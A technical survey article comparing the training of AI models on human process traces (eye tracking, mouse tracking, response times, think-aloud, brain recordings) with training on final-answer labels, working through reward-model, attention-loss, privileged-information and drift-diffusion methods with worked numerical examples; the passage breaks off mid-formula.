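# Training AI on traces of human attention and reasoning, compared with labels on final answers

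## What a final label leaves out

When people teach AI systems directly, they mostly do it by labeling final answers. A radiologist marks a scan as showing a tumor, a crowd worker tags a photograph "cow", or a paid rater picks the better of two chatbot responses, and developers train a model to reproduce those labels. A smaller body of research in computer vision, language processing, robotics and neuroscience also records what people did while choosing a label: where they looked, how long they took, what they said aloud, and how their brains and bodies responded. Researchers then train models on that record too, hoping the models will learn something from it that they would not learn from the labels alone.

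In an experiment reported in *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025), a rater read a prompt (the text a user gives a chatbot) asking for interesting flavorings for beef patties, followed by two responses. One suggested a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix. The other was a rambling passage about mayonnaise, which included the remark that people use it as a weapon. The rater lingered on that remark and then chose the response that contained it. An ordinary dataset would record the prompt, the two responses and the choice, and leave out the pause. The pause doesn't explain the choice, since it could mean amusement, disbelief or confusion, but it does show that the remark held the rater's attention.

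Raters often hesitate this way. In the experiment, three raters judged each of 1,000 pairs of responses. In 54% of trials, the rater went back to the prompt or a response after leaving it.

The click is an outcome label, a human verdict on a finished item. Class names and correct answers are also outcome labels. An outcome label that records which of two responses a person prefers is a preference label. The pauses and rereading are part of a process trace, a record of what the person did while reaching the verdict.

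### From a click to a reward

Preference labels matter because developers use them to train language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard recipe, which made the first ChatGPT possible. Developers first train a language model to follow requests. They then collect preference labels on responses and train a second model, the reward model, to predict which response people will prefer. The reward model scores each response to a prompt with a single number. Finally, developers adjust the language model so that its responses score higher.

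The usual reward model follows the Bradley–Terry rule, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that every response has a hidden strength, a positive number, and that the chance of a judge preferring A to B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If each strength is written as the exponential of a score, the rule becomes:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = score of A − score of B

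This S-shaped curve is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to both doesn't change it.

For each labeled pair, the developer's program computes the probability that the reward model currently gives to the rater's choice. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. It is about 0.05 if the model scores the chosen response three points higher than the other, and about 3.05 if it scores it three points lower. The program then makes small changes to the model to reduce the total penalty.

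The only information this calculation takes from the rater is which response they chose, so a rater who knew at once and one who guessed change the scores by the same amount. Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation*, make this criticism of preference training in general, and add that developers often discard confidence ratings even when they have asked for them. Lambert describes some early projects that had raters mark how strongly they preferred one response on an eight-point scale, then reduced the answer to a binary choice before training.

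Collecting many labels can make up for part of this. If a hundred people judge the same pair and split 55 to 45, their labels show that the choice was close, and a reward model can learn something similar from many comparable pairs. But developers rarely collect a hundred judgments on one pair. The public dataset that de Langis and colleagues drew their pairs from had one rater per pair.

The rule also rests on assumptions that real raters break. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four: preferences are transitive (whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C), one number captures everything people care about, only the difference in scores matters, and it makes no difference who the rater is. Process traces are most relevant to the last assumption, because they can show that one rater read both responses to the end while another skimmed.

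### Kinds of process trace, and what they cost

Eye tracking gives the most detailed picture of visual attention. Eyes move in jumps, and people take in most visual information during the brief pauses between them, called fixations. Researchers have to choose a cutoff for what counts as a fixation. Papadopoulos and colleagues counted one when the gaze stayed within one degree of visual angle for at least 100 milliseconds. Adding up the durations of all fixations on a word gives its total reading time. Doing the same for each region of a picture gives an attention map, a set of weights over the parts of an image or text. The term also covers weights that show what a model relied on, so researchers can compare human maps with a model's. They often do so to study grounding, the link between a model's claim and the part of the input that supports it.

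*To Words and Beyond* (2026) calls eye tracking the gold standard for reading times, since people can read naturally while the device tracks their eyes word by word. In self-paced reading, which needs no eye tracker, people press a key to see each new word. The delay between reading and pressing shifts some of one word's effect onto the time recorded for the next.

Eye tracking requires people to come to a laboratory and sit in front of a calibrated device. Webcams can track eye movements without the visit, but less accurately. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) used webcams to track crowd workers' eyes while they judged chatbot responses, and also logged their mouse movements about ten times a second.

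Another substitute is mouse tracking over blurred text. The page is out of focus except for a small window around the cursor, so people must move the mouse along the lines to read. The cursor's position stands in for the eye's, and its movements give a reading time for each word. De Langis and colleagues used this method, as did *Modeling Bottom-up Information Quality during Language Processing* (2025), which reports that the resulting times correlate strongly with those from eye trackers. Readers in the 2025 study received £3.75 for a session with a median length of 25 minutes. The method slows people down, which was the main complaint in de Langis and colleagues' pilot.

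Participants' pay accounts for only a small part of the difference in price. De Langis and colleagues paid $3 for a tutorial and ten judgments, or 30 cents a judgment. Papadopoulos and colleagues paid $20 for sixty judgments in a laboratory, or 33 cents each. Eye tracking is hard to scale because it requires a device, a room, calibration and participants who come in person.

Response time, the time a person takes to give a verdict, is easy to collect because any labeling website can log it. It is also the least detailed of the traces, with only one number per verdict. In Papadopoulos and colleagues' experiment it averaged 11 seconds, but that figure doesn't distinguish careful comparison from distraction.

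In a think-aloud session, people say what they are thinking while they work on a task. Recording a session requires only a microphone, but it takes the participant's time, plus that of whoever transcribes and checks the recording. Unlike the other traces, think-aloud data comes in words, so a language model can train on the transcript directly. The method depends on people noticing and reporting their own thoughts correctly.

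Brain recordings are among the more expensive traces to collect. Electroencephalography (EEG) picks up electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic fields produced by the same activity and locates it more precisely. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen in excellent spatial detail, but the participant has to lie inside a magnet (*Implicit Analysis of Perceptual Multimedia Experience Based on Physiological Response*, 2018). *Scaling laws for decoding images from brain activity* (Banville, Benchetrit and colleagues, 2025) estimates from published price lists that an hour of recording costs roughly $263 for EEG, $550 for MEG and $935 to $1,093 for fMRI, depending on the strength of the scanner. Body signals such as heart rate, skin conductance and pupil width need much simpler sensors.

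According to Lambert, as of 2026 a human preference label costs a developer around $1, sometimes more than $10, while a label from another AI model costs less than a cent. Logging the rater's timing or mouse movements adds almost nothing to the price of a human label, but putting the rater in a brain scanner would add much more.

Many researchers avoid the expense of recording gaze by using synthetic gaze, which a model predicts from the text or image alone. Synthetic gaze is cheap and works on any dataset. It may show which words readers in general dwell on, but it cannot show that the person who gave a label hesitated over a particular pair.

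### Two things called process supervision

The phrase "process supervision" has two easily confused meanings. It can mean training a model on a record of how a human works, or having a human judge the steps a model takes. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, an essay from Ought, a research organization that builds AI tools for reasoning, uses the second meaning. Its running example is a literature review. A developer could train a system on whether its final conclusions turn out to be right, or break the review into steps (find candidate papers, check whether each is a randomized trial, discard the weak ones, combine the rest) and supervise each step.

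A step label is a person's verdict on one step of a model's reasoning. It has more in common with an outcome label than with a process trace, because it omits how the person reached the verdict. A rater who marks line four of a model's proof as wrong might have seen the error instantly or reread the line six times, and the label doesn't show which. Researchers could also record a trace of how the rater judged the line.

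*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a roadmap of ways neuroscience might make AI safer, treats training on brain data as a form of process supervision and mentions that process supervision has improved mathematical reasoning in language models. Those improvements came from step labels, which tell the model whether each step was good. A gaze path or a brain scan doesn't include that judgment, and the person it came from may have been making a mistake at the time. Success with step labels is therefore only weak evidence that human traces will help.

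### Why a trace might teach more

Part of the interest in traces comes from scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot reliably judge unaided. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) describe two definitions of the idea. The earlier one, from 2016, is about making good use of limited human oversight. The later one, from 2022, is about supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors. Bodkin and colleagues think the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human reviewers well before the output becomes too hard for experts to follow. They know of no documented case of a leading developer using scalable oversight protocols in production.

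Approaches to the problem include having models debate, splitting hard questions into easier ones and, as *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) notes, labeling individual steps. Research also has to account for bias in the supervisors, since *Confirmation bias* (2025) warns that even well-trained judges may start a task believing that the model is competent, and lean toward approving its work. If human judgments will be scarce and sometimes unreliable, it would be useful to get more information from each one, or at least to know which ones to trust.

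Mineault and colleagues argue that a person's behavior does not always reflect the process that produced it. A model trained only to match the behavior can therefore learn a shortcut that fails badly when conditions change. Their roadmap gives a well-known example from image recognition, in which a system labels a cow on sand as a camel because it has learned to rely on the background. Every "cow" label in its training data could have been correct, but the labels didn't show whether people had chosen them because of the animal or the grass. A record of people looking at the animal would help to show this. They therefore argue that training on how people decide, as well as what they decide, could align models with people more deeply and help the models generalize to unfamiliar situations.

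They expect traces to help most where labels are hardest to get. Moral judgments are difficult to label, and a driver who swerves in time may be unable to explain how. In other cases, the target is a hidden state, such as intent or insincerity, that may not match what the person does. Their evidence in 2024 was modest. In small experiments, models trained on such data performed better when conditions changed, but there was no clear demonstration that brain data had improved a model in a way directly relevant to safety. They also concede that brain data would have to compete with ordinary behavioral data on information per dollar.

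### Why it might not

Human eyes see sharply only near the center of the visual field, so people must look at things one after another. A model that takes in a whole image or page at once doesn't have this constraint. Part of a gaze path only compensates for the eye's limits, and some rereading may compensate for the limits of memory, since people forget the first response while reading the second. Training a model to copy these patterns could pass on the limitations without the benefit. Mineault and colleagues say that naively copying the brain would reproduce human weaknesses along with strengths, and they recommend choosing which properties to imitate.

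Traces also reflect reading habits. De Langis and colleagues found that raters often skipped the ends of responses, especially those they rejected. A model that learned to weight text the same way would give the least weight to the last lines, where mistakes can occur as easily as anywhere else. Chang and colleagues found that page layout also affects where people look. When two responses appeared side by side, readers concentrated on the opening words of the right-hand one, but on the left they focused around the end of the first line and the start of the next few. Individual readers also differed sharply, and some barely read the responses at all.

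Measurement noise is another problem. When Chang and colleagues added webcam gaze to mouse data, their reward model predicted preferences slightly better. But the language models they trained on its predictions improved only about half as much as those trained with mouse data alone, and did worst on long responses. Chang and colleagues suspect the reward model overfit to noise in the gaze signal.

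That result is a reason not to treat "did the trace help?" as one question. A trace can make a model more accurate without changing how it reaches its answers, or move its attention toward the places people look without making it more accurate. A gain in accuracy can also have nothing to do with the human content of the trace, because almost any additional training signal may keep a model from fitting its data too closely. Researchers can check for this with a scrambled-trace control, a comparison run that replaces the human traces with random, inverted or mismatched ones. If the model improves just as much with another person's gaze or with random dots, the human content of the trace did not cause the improvement.

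## How a human trace enters training

Training reduces a total penalty called the loss. With outcome labels alone, the loss depends only on the difference between the model's answers and the labels. Researchers have found five ways to also use a process trace. They can add a term to the loss that compares attention maps, have the model predict the trace, give the model the trace as an input, use the trace to weight or filter the labels, or have a stronger model turn it into new training examples. Only a model that takes the trace as an input still needs it after training.

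### An added loss on attention

Most current vision and language models are transformers, which divide an image into patches and give each patch a weight when combining information. Those weights sum to one, so they can serve as the model's attention map. Pani, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *GazeAct*, built human maps in the same format. Twenty people steered robot arms while watching camera footage on a screen, and an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The researchers turned each gaze point into a blurred spot, combined the spots over a short time window, added up the weight within each patch and scaled the totals to sum to one. They then trained the robot's controller with this loss:

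total loss = task loss + λ × KL(human map ‖ model map)

The task loss measures errors in the output, which here is the robot's movements. The number λ (lambda) sets how much the gaze counts. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

KL(human ‖ model) = Σ hᵢ ln(hᵢ / mᵢ)

Here hᵢ and mᵢ are the human and model weights on region i, and a region with no human weight adds nothing. The unit is the nat, because the formula uses natural logarithms. The divergence is zero when the maps are identical and has no upper limit.

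Suppose an image has four regions, and the human map is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0). A model that spreads its attention evenly has the map (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), and its penalty is:

0.6 ln(0.6/0.25) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.25) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.25) = 0.525 + 0.055 − 0.092 ≈ 0.49 nats

If training moves the model's map to (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1), only the first region still contributes to the penalty, which falls to 0.6 ln(0.6/0.5), or about 0.11 nats.

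The model computes its attention weights from a raw score for each region. The penalty raises or lowers each score in proportion to the human weight minus the model's weight. For the evenly spread map, those differences are +0.35, +0.05, −0.15 and −0.25, so attention moves mostly from the fourth region to the first.

The order of the two maps in the formula matters. In this order, the divergence is particularly sensitive to places that people looked at and the model nearly ignored, as *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments* (2026) explains. If the model in the example gave the first region a weight of 0.01, that region alone would add about 2.5 nats. *FSDAM* (2025), which trains a model to predict where drivers look, uses this order so that the predictions cover every place the drivers fixated. With little data, the predicted maps were too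 diffuse, so the method needs another term to sharpen them.

*Gaze-VLM* (Pani and Yang, 2025) reverses the order, which makes the penalty large where the model attends to something people ignored. In the four-region example, the reversed penalty would be infinite because the model gives some weight to a region with zero human weight. Developers can also replace the divergence with another loss. *ChartGaze* (2025) compared the divergence with other losses on charts and found that one alternative produced maps so narrow that they missed critical points.

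If λ is too large, the model will copy the human map even when this makes it worse at its task. Suppose the fourth region contains something the model needs that people didn't look at because they already knew it was there. Keeping a tenth of the model's attention on that region adds 0.11 nats to the attention loss, before multiplying by λ. If this also lowers the task loss by 0.05, the total loss falls at λ = 0.1, where the penalty is only 0.011. At λ = 10 the penalty is 1.1, so training will move the attention away.

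Pani, Yuan and colleagues saw this on real robots. Across six tasks with 100 attempts each, the robot succeeded 59.5% of the time without gaze and 73.5% of the time with λ = 0.001. At λ = 0.01, ten times the best setting, the gain was gone and the robot succeeded 58.0% of the time. At λ = 10 it succeeded 38.0% of the time. Pani and Yang, who trained models to describe first-person video, got their best results at λ = 100 and slightly worse ones at 1,000. A suitable λ depends on the size of the task loss and on how the program adds up the penalty, so the two sets of values aren't comparable and developers have to search for a suitable λ each time.

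### The trace as an output or an input

A model can also learn to predict the trace. Developers give the network a second output, which might estimate the total reading time of each word while the main output classifies the sentence. They add the error in that estimate to the loss. Both outputs use the same inner layers, so learning to predict reading times changes the information available to the classifier. Developers can remove the second output after training.

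*Measuring Human Perception to Improve Open Set Recognition* (2022) uses human response times to train an image classifier. The classifier has several exits, points at which it can stop computing and give an answer. An added loss trains it to use early exits for images that people recognized quickly and later exits for images that took them longer.

Training a model to predict gaze as well as classify doesn't force it to base its classifications on what people looked at, since it could use different internal features for each task. An attention loss acts more directly because it changes the weights the model uses to combine information.

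Using the trace as an input does not change the loss, and the model learns from the labels how much to rely on the trace. But every new item then needs a trace. Reward models with gaze inputs, such as the one in *Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2024), use synthetic gaze to avoid recording it for each item.

Pani and Yang tried gaze both as an input and in an attention loss. Their models took first-person video and predicted what the camera wearer would do next, and a program scored each prediction by how close its meaning was to a reference description. The ordinary model scored 0.653. Drawing the gaze on the video frames raised the score to 0.687, and supplying gaze coordinates as text raised it to 0.702. The model trained with the attention loss scored 0.751 and used no gaze data at test time. This is one system and one task, but the result suggests that gaze can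 be more useful as a training target than as an input.

### Weights, filters and written examples

The simplest use of a trace is to decide how much each label counts. The developer multiplies the label's penalty by a weight based on the trace. In the reward model described earlier, a label that contradicts a three-point lead has a penalty of about 3.05. A weight of 0.2 cuts that to 0.61, so the label changes the model a fifth as much, and a weight of zero removes the label.

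*Guiding Machine Perception with Psychophysics* (2022) subtracts the average reaction time for each item from the maximum and uses the difference as a penalty in the loss, so the penalty is largest for the items people handled fastest. Reaction times generally improved the models and were more useful than records of people's accuracy.

Timing can also be used to filter data. *SATBench* (2022) asked people to classify images at the sound of a beep, and excluded 45 of 193 participants because more than half of their responses came over 100 milliseconds too early or too late. *SATBench* collected this data to test models, but developers could screen training labels the same way. They would first have to decide what the timing means, since a quick answer can come from an easy item or a careless rater.

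A trace can also help to write training data. In *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze*, Sarch, Campbell and colleagues (2026) gave a large model an image, a question and the points where a person had fixated while answering. The model wrote a series of reasoning steps, each with the image location it referred to. The researchers withheld the correct answer so that the model had to work from the image rather than justify a known answer. The model wrote 25 versions for each trial, then reviewed them for wrong answers, repetition and contradictions, and the researchers discarded the ones it flagged. They trained a smaller model to imitate the rest. In use, the smaller model receives only the image and the question.

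Examples made this way contain the large model's knowledge as well as the person's gaze, so an improvement could come from either. Sarch and colleagues therefore also had the large model write some examples without gaze and others with gaze shuffled between questions.

### Why data available only in training can help

Vapnik and Vashist (2009), in *A new learning paradigm*, developed a theory called learning using privileged information. It describes when a model can benefit from information that is available about the training examples but not about new cases. Vapnik and Izmailov (2015), in *Learning Using Privileged Information*, give the example of a program that classifies biopsy images during surgery, when there is no time to consult a pathologist. The program could learn from pathologists' written reports on old images, even though new images won't come with reports.

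The theory concerns support vector machines, an older kind of classifier that draws a boundary between two classes and tries to leave a clear margin on each side. When the classes overlap, some training examples fall inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary. The method gives each example a slack, the amount by which it misses the margin. Slack is zero for easy examples and large for hard or mislabeled ones. If N numbers describe the boundary, the learner has to estimate N + n quantities from n examples.

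Suppose a teacher could tell the learner every slack. The learner would then only have to find the N numbers for the boundary, and it could tell which examples not to rely on too heavily. Vapnik and Izmailov show that without the teacher, the gap between the learner's error rate and that of the best available boundary shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples. With the teacher, it shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Ignoring constants, getting the gap down to about 0.3 percentage points takes 100,000 examples without the teacher and 320 with it.

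No real teacher knows the slacks, so *Learning to Transfer Privileged Information* (2014) describes privileged information as a proxy from which the learner estimates how hard each example is. Response time is a natural candidate for this proxy. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, analyzed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. They averaged 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

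But the faster rate is a best case, and the conditions for it are strict:

- The rule that turns privileged information into slacks has to be simple. According to *On the Capacity Limits of Privileged ERM* (2023), the improvement that Vapnik and Vashist derived arises when the privileged information is low-dimensional.
- The learner has to work out that rule faster than learners normally do. Vapnik and Izmailov acknowledge that the standard rate is again about 1/√n, which would cancel the advantage. They offer it only as a guess that a good teacher can choose information that does better.

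Very detailed privileged information may not help. *Learning Using Privileged Information: SVM+ and Weighted SVM* (2013) shows that if the extra data can reproduce any pattern of slacks, and nothing in the loss discourages complicated rules, the learner finds the same boundary as an ordinary support vector machine. A raw gaze recording contains thousands of numbers per example, so this result is a reason to condense it into a map or a reading time first. The paper also shows that suitable weights on the labels can reproduce any solution SVM+ finds with privileged information.

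The proofs don't extend to neural networks trained with an attention loss. Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information* (2024) that theory gives little reason to expect a benefit from the extra data outside special cases. The data must make the answer easier to predict, and the model must be able to express what it learned using only its ordinary inputs. Gaze on a tumor could meet the second requirement because the tumor is visible in the scan, but gaze that depended on something the radiologist had read in the patient's file could not.

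Provodin and colleagues tested two popular methods on four real datasets, which covered online shopping, heart disease, asteroids, and smoking and drinking. Models that could still use the privileged data when making predictions did better on all four. In predicting repeat purchases, for example, they scored 73.2, against 63.1 for models that never had the data. But models that had it only in training did no better than those without it, and one of the methods did clearly worse on smoking and drinking. So data that helps a model make predictions doesn't necessarily help if the model has it only in training. None of the datasets included gaze, and neither method was an attention loss, so training on human traces might still help.

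### What a convincing study compares

A study of human traces needs three comparisons. The most basic is with a model trained on the same labels without the trace, which shows whether the trace helped. The two models must otherwise match, including in training time, network design and tuning. Provodin and colleagues reran an experiment on handwritten digits in which privileged information had seemed to help, and the advantage disappeared once all the models trained for longer. In another experiment, they replaced the privileged data with zeros and got identical results, so the benefit had come from the network's design. Pani and Yang's attention loss also required extra layers, and adding two such layers without any gaze data raised the score from 0.653 to 0.670. If researchers try several values of λ and report the best, they should try as many settings for the labels-only model.

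The scrambled-trace control rules out the possibility that any additional signal would have helped. In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) found that random attention maps helped models about as much as human ones. Scrambling with random maps tests whether the trace needs any human content, while using real gaze from a different image keeps general habits, such as looking near the center, and removes only the connection to the item.

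A scrambled trace can also make performance worse, so outperforming one doesn't show that the real trace helps. When Pani, Yuan and colleagues trained their robot toward a uniform map, it succeeded in 49.5% of attempts, compared with 59.5% for the robot trained without gaze. Maps concentrated on the center of the image gave 55.5%. Real gaze gave 73.5%, and maps from a program that estimates where people look gave 67.2%, so more than half of the improvement was available without tracking anyone's eyes.

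Researchers have to measure more than accuracy to find out whether a trace changes how a model reaches its answers. A closer match between the model's attention map and the human one is weak evidence, because an attention loss directly trains the model to produce that match. *ChartGaze* used a better test, blurring the parts of a chart that people had looked at. The gaze-trained model's accuracy fell from 67.9% to 60.8%, so it had been relying on those parts.

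The remaining comparison is with a model trained on more labels, bought with the money that the traces would have cost. It tests whether traces are a better use of the budget than extra labels. Saab, Dunnmon and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Sample Complexity with Observational Supervision*, found that gaze could cut the number of labeled examples needed for a given performance by as much as half. At that rate, gaze saves money only if recording it costs less than the label does. A trace can cost much more than a label and still save money when labels are few and the trace is very informative. In a simulation by Provodin and colleagues, adding each example's exact distance from the boundary as privileged information raised accuracy from 87% to 95% with 200 examples. The labels-only model needed between 1,000 and 2,000 examples to catch up.

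However, more labels can't always replace a trace. If raters split 55 to 45 over two responses, the responses may be almost equally good, or one may have a serious flaw that is hard to notice. Xing shows that collecting more labels measures the split more precisely without revealing which explanation is right. It is also expensive, because if raters pick up only half as much of a difference, it takes about four times as many labels to establish which response is better. In the experiment with the bars, a single choice carried 0.0001 bits of information about the size of the difference, while the response time carried 0.035 bits. Response time still carries very little information per trial, but logging it costs almost nothing.

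## What response time and reading path reveal about a preference label

A preference label records which response a rater chose, but not how strongly they preferred it. Strength matters even if a reward model only has to rank responses correctly. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. If someone strongly prefers A to C but only slightly prefers A to B, they probably also prefer B to C, even if they never compared those two. Strength matters more when outcomes are uncertain. The choice between a reliably mediocre action and one that is usually good but occasionally disastrous depends on how much worse the disaster would be.

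Developers can ask raters how strongly they prefer their choice, but this takes them extra effort, and people aren't always good at judging this. Recording response time requires no extra effort from raters, and people tend to choose faster when they have a clear preference.

### The drift-diffusion model

Psychologists often explain this pattern with the drift-diffusion model, which treats a choice as a gradual accumulation of evidence:

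1. The rater's tally of evidence starts at zero. Positive values favor response A and negative values favor response B.
2. The tally drifts toward the response the rater likes better, at a rate equal to the difference between the scores they would give the two. Random noise also pushes it up and down.
3. The rater stops when the tally reaches one of two barriers, at +a and −a. They choose A at the upper barrier and B at the lower one.

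A large score difference moves the tally quickly to one barrier, so choices are fast and consistent. When the difference is small, noise has more influence, and the tally can take a long time to reach a barrier and may reach either one. Higher barriers represent a more cautious rater, who waits for more evidence and so chooses more slowly and consistently.

If d is the score of A minus the score of B, the model gives:

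P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2ad))

expected decision time = a × tanh(ad) / d, or a² when d = 0

The function tanh is S-shaped and runs from −1 to 1. The formula for the choice is the Bradley–Terry rule with the score difference multiplied by 2a. So the drift-diffusion model makes the same kind of prediction about choices as an ordinary reward model, and also predicts response time.

The two formulas combine neatly if the barriers are at +1 and −1 and a choice of A counts as +1 and a choice of B as −1:

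d = E[choice] / E[time]

E stands for the average over many repetitions. The noise averages to zero, so the tally's average final position equals the drift rate multiplied by the average time. The tally always ends at +1 or −1, the same number as the choice.

Suppose that raters judge two pairs of responses, the first with a score difference of 3 and the second with a difference of 4. They choose the better response 99.75% of the time for the first pair and 99.97% of the time for the second. Ten thousand labels on each pair would include about 25 choices of the worse response for the first and 3 for the second, and a hundred labels on each would usually be unanimous. The expected decision times are 0.33 for the first pair and 0.25 for the second, in the model's units of time, so the second is about a quarter shorter.

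Individual decision times vary a lot, with standard deviations of 0.19 and 0.12 in this example, so one timed choice is weak evidence. Researchers would need about 31 timed choices on each pair for the gap between the two average times to be twice its standard error, a common threshold for telling averages apart. With labels alone, they would need about 2,500.

### From bandits to reward models

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced this idea to bandit problems, in which a program has to find the best of several options on a limited budget. Here the program repeatedly shows a person two options to choose between, and the budget is the person's time. The problem is linear, meaning each option's score is a weighted sum of its known features, so the program only has to learn the weights. It shows each pair several times,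 divides the average choice by the average decision time, and fits the weights to these ratios by ordinary linear regression.

Li and colleagues use an online store as an example. Shoppers skip most products, so a list of skips barely separates products they mildly dislike from products they would never buy. The speed of each skip could separate them. Without response times, a program can get more information from each choice by presenting pairs of options that a person likes about equally, but people take longer to choose between those, and the program can't identify those pairs in advance.

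They tested the method on three datasets of human choices and response times. They fitted the drift-diffusion model to each participant and then simulated that participant's answers to the program's questions. Programs that used response times picked the wrong option less often than programs that used only choices. Subtracting the time people need to take in the options before they start deciding made little difference. But the simulated participants followed the drift-diffusion model by design, so real people's response times might not have helped as much.

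This method needs several answers about the same pair, and developers usually collect one. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, removed that requirement and extended the approach to neural networks. A natural way to start is to train one model to predict the average decision time for each pair, and a reward model to make the score difference times the predicted time match the choice:

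naive loss = (y − d × t)²

Here y is the choice (+1 or −1), t is the predicted time and d is the score difference that the reward model is learning. Any error in t directly causes an error in d. If the true difference is 3 and t is 20% too high, the average loss is smallest at d = 2.5. Errors in t are hard to avoid because decision times are noisy and depend on the score difference in a complicated way.

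Sawarni and colleagues add a correction that uses the observed time, T, and a rough first estimate of the score difference, d₀, which can come from ordinary training on labels:

orthogonal loss = (y − (T − t) × d₀ − d × t)²

If t is too high, T − t is negative on average and offsets most of the mistake. Working through the algebra, the remaining error in d is:

(true d − d₀) × (true average time − t) / t

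The errors in the two supporting estimates now affect the result only through their product. If d₀ is 2.5 and t is again 20% too high, the average loss is smallest at about 2.92 instead of 2.5. Statisticians call a loss orthogonal when small errors in its supporting estimates have almost no effect on the result.

They also proved that when scores are weighted sums of features, the variance of estimates from labels alone grows exponentially with the size of the score differences. With response times, it grows only linearly. The table gives figures for the simplest case, in which every pair has the same score difference and the barriers are at +1 and −1. The number of labels needed for a given precision is proportional to the variance.

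| Score difference | Chance of choosing the better response | Expected decision time | Relative variance, labels only | Relative variance, labels and times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 | 14 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 99.75% | 0.33 | 101 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 | 746 | 4.0 |

At a difference of 3, training on labels alone takes about 34 times as many labels as training on labels and response times together. Response times help mostly on pairs where raters almost always make the same choice, and add very little on close pairs, where the labels are least reliable.

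Preference data for chatbots seems to contain many close pairs. In the experiment by de Langis and colleagues, two raters judging the same pair agreed only 59% of the time. If all the pairs were equally difficult, this agreement rate would correspond to a score difference of about 0.45, at which using response times would reduce the number of labels needed by roughly one in eight. Real pairs vary in difficulty, and response times would help more on the clearer ones. Raters with strong but opposite preferences can also produce a low rate of agreement.

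Sawarni and colleagues' largest experiment used Pick-a-Pic, a public dataset of about 500,000 examples of preferences between generated images. They simulated the choices and decision times, rather than using human ones, from differences in the scores given by PickScore, an existing model of people's image preferences. The reward model trained with the orthogonal loss recovered these differences more accurately, and picked better images, than models trained with the naive loss or on labels alone.

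A smaller simulation separates the effect of using response times from the effect of the orthogonal correction. With the barriers at +2.5 and −2.5, the mean squared error was 20.2 with labels alone, 13.2 with the naive loss and 10.1 with the orthogonal loss. The average score lost by choosing the wrong option was 0.376, 0.317 and 0.309, respectively. The correction made the scores noticeably more accurate, but most of the improvement in decisions came from using response times at all.

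### When raters differ

Sawarni and colleagues assume that all raters share the same scores. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* and try to estimate the average preference of a varied group.

Labels alone can give the wrong average preference. Suppose that 70% of raters prefer A by 1 point and 30% prefer B by 4 points. B is ahead by half a point on average, but about 62% of the labels favor A, so a standard reward model will score A higher. More labels won't correct this, but response times can, because the raters who prefer B decide about three times as fast, on average, as those who prefer A. Echenique and colleagues weight each choice by a function of its response time, so that faster choices generally count for more. They prove that the estimate approaches the true average preference as the number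 of raters grows, even if every rater is anonymous and gives only one label.

One test of the method used real response times from 98 people who chose between less money today and more later. The goal was to estimate the group's average weights for money and delay from a pool of anonymous choices. With 5,000 choices, the estimate had a cosine similarity of about 0.998 to the target, where 1 means the relative weights are exactly right. Labels alone were already close, leveling off at 0.993 to 0.994. A choice between two amounts of money also takes much less reading than a choice between two chatbot responses.

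*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies reward models that adapt to a new kind of rater from a few examples in the prompt, without further training. It shows theoretically that labels alone are not enough for this to work with every kind of rater, but that adding response times is enough if the raters follow the drift-diffusion model.

Echenique and colleagues can estimate the height of the barriers from response times, but they assume that all raters have the same barriers. They acknowledge that caution may vary between raters and over time. Suppose a hasty rater has barriers at +0.5 and −0.5 and a true score difference of 1. The rater's average choice is 0.46 and their average time is 0.23. Dividing the first by the second gives 2, so haste has doubled the apparent strength of the preference. A reward model that weights preferences by strength will give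 this rater extra influence because of their haste. Paying raters by the item encourages such haste.

ResponseRank, a method by Kaufmann and colleagues, sorts each rater's choices from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give larger score gaps to the faster ones. This avoids comparing one person's times with another's. The method uses only the order, so it doesn't need a formula linking seconds to strength of preference.

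Suppose a rater chose A over B in 1.2 seconds and C over D in 2.3 seconds. Let g₁ be the reward model's score for A minus its score for B, and g₂ its score for C minus its score for D. The training program calculates the probability of the observed order as:

e^g₁ / (e^g₁ + e^g₂ + 1) × e^g₂ / (e^g₂ + 1)

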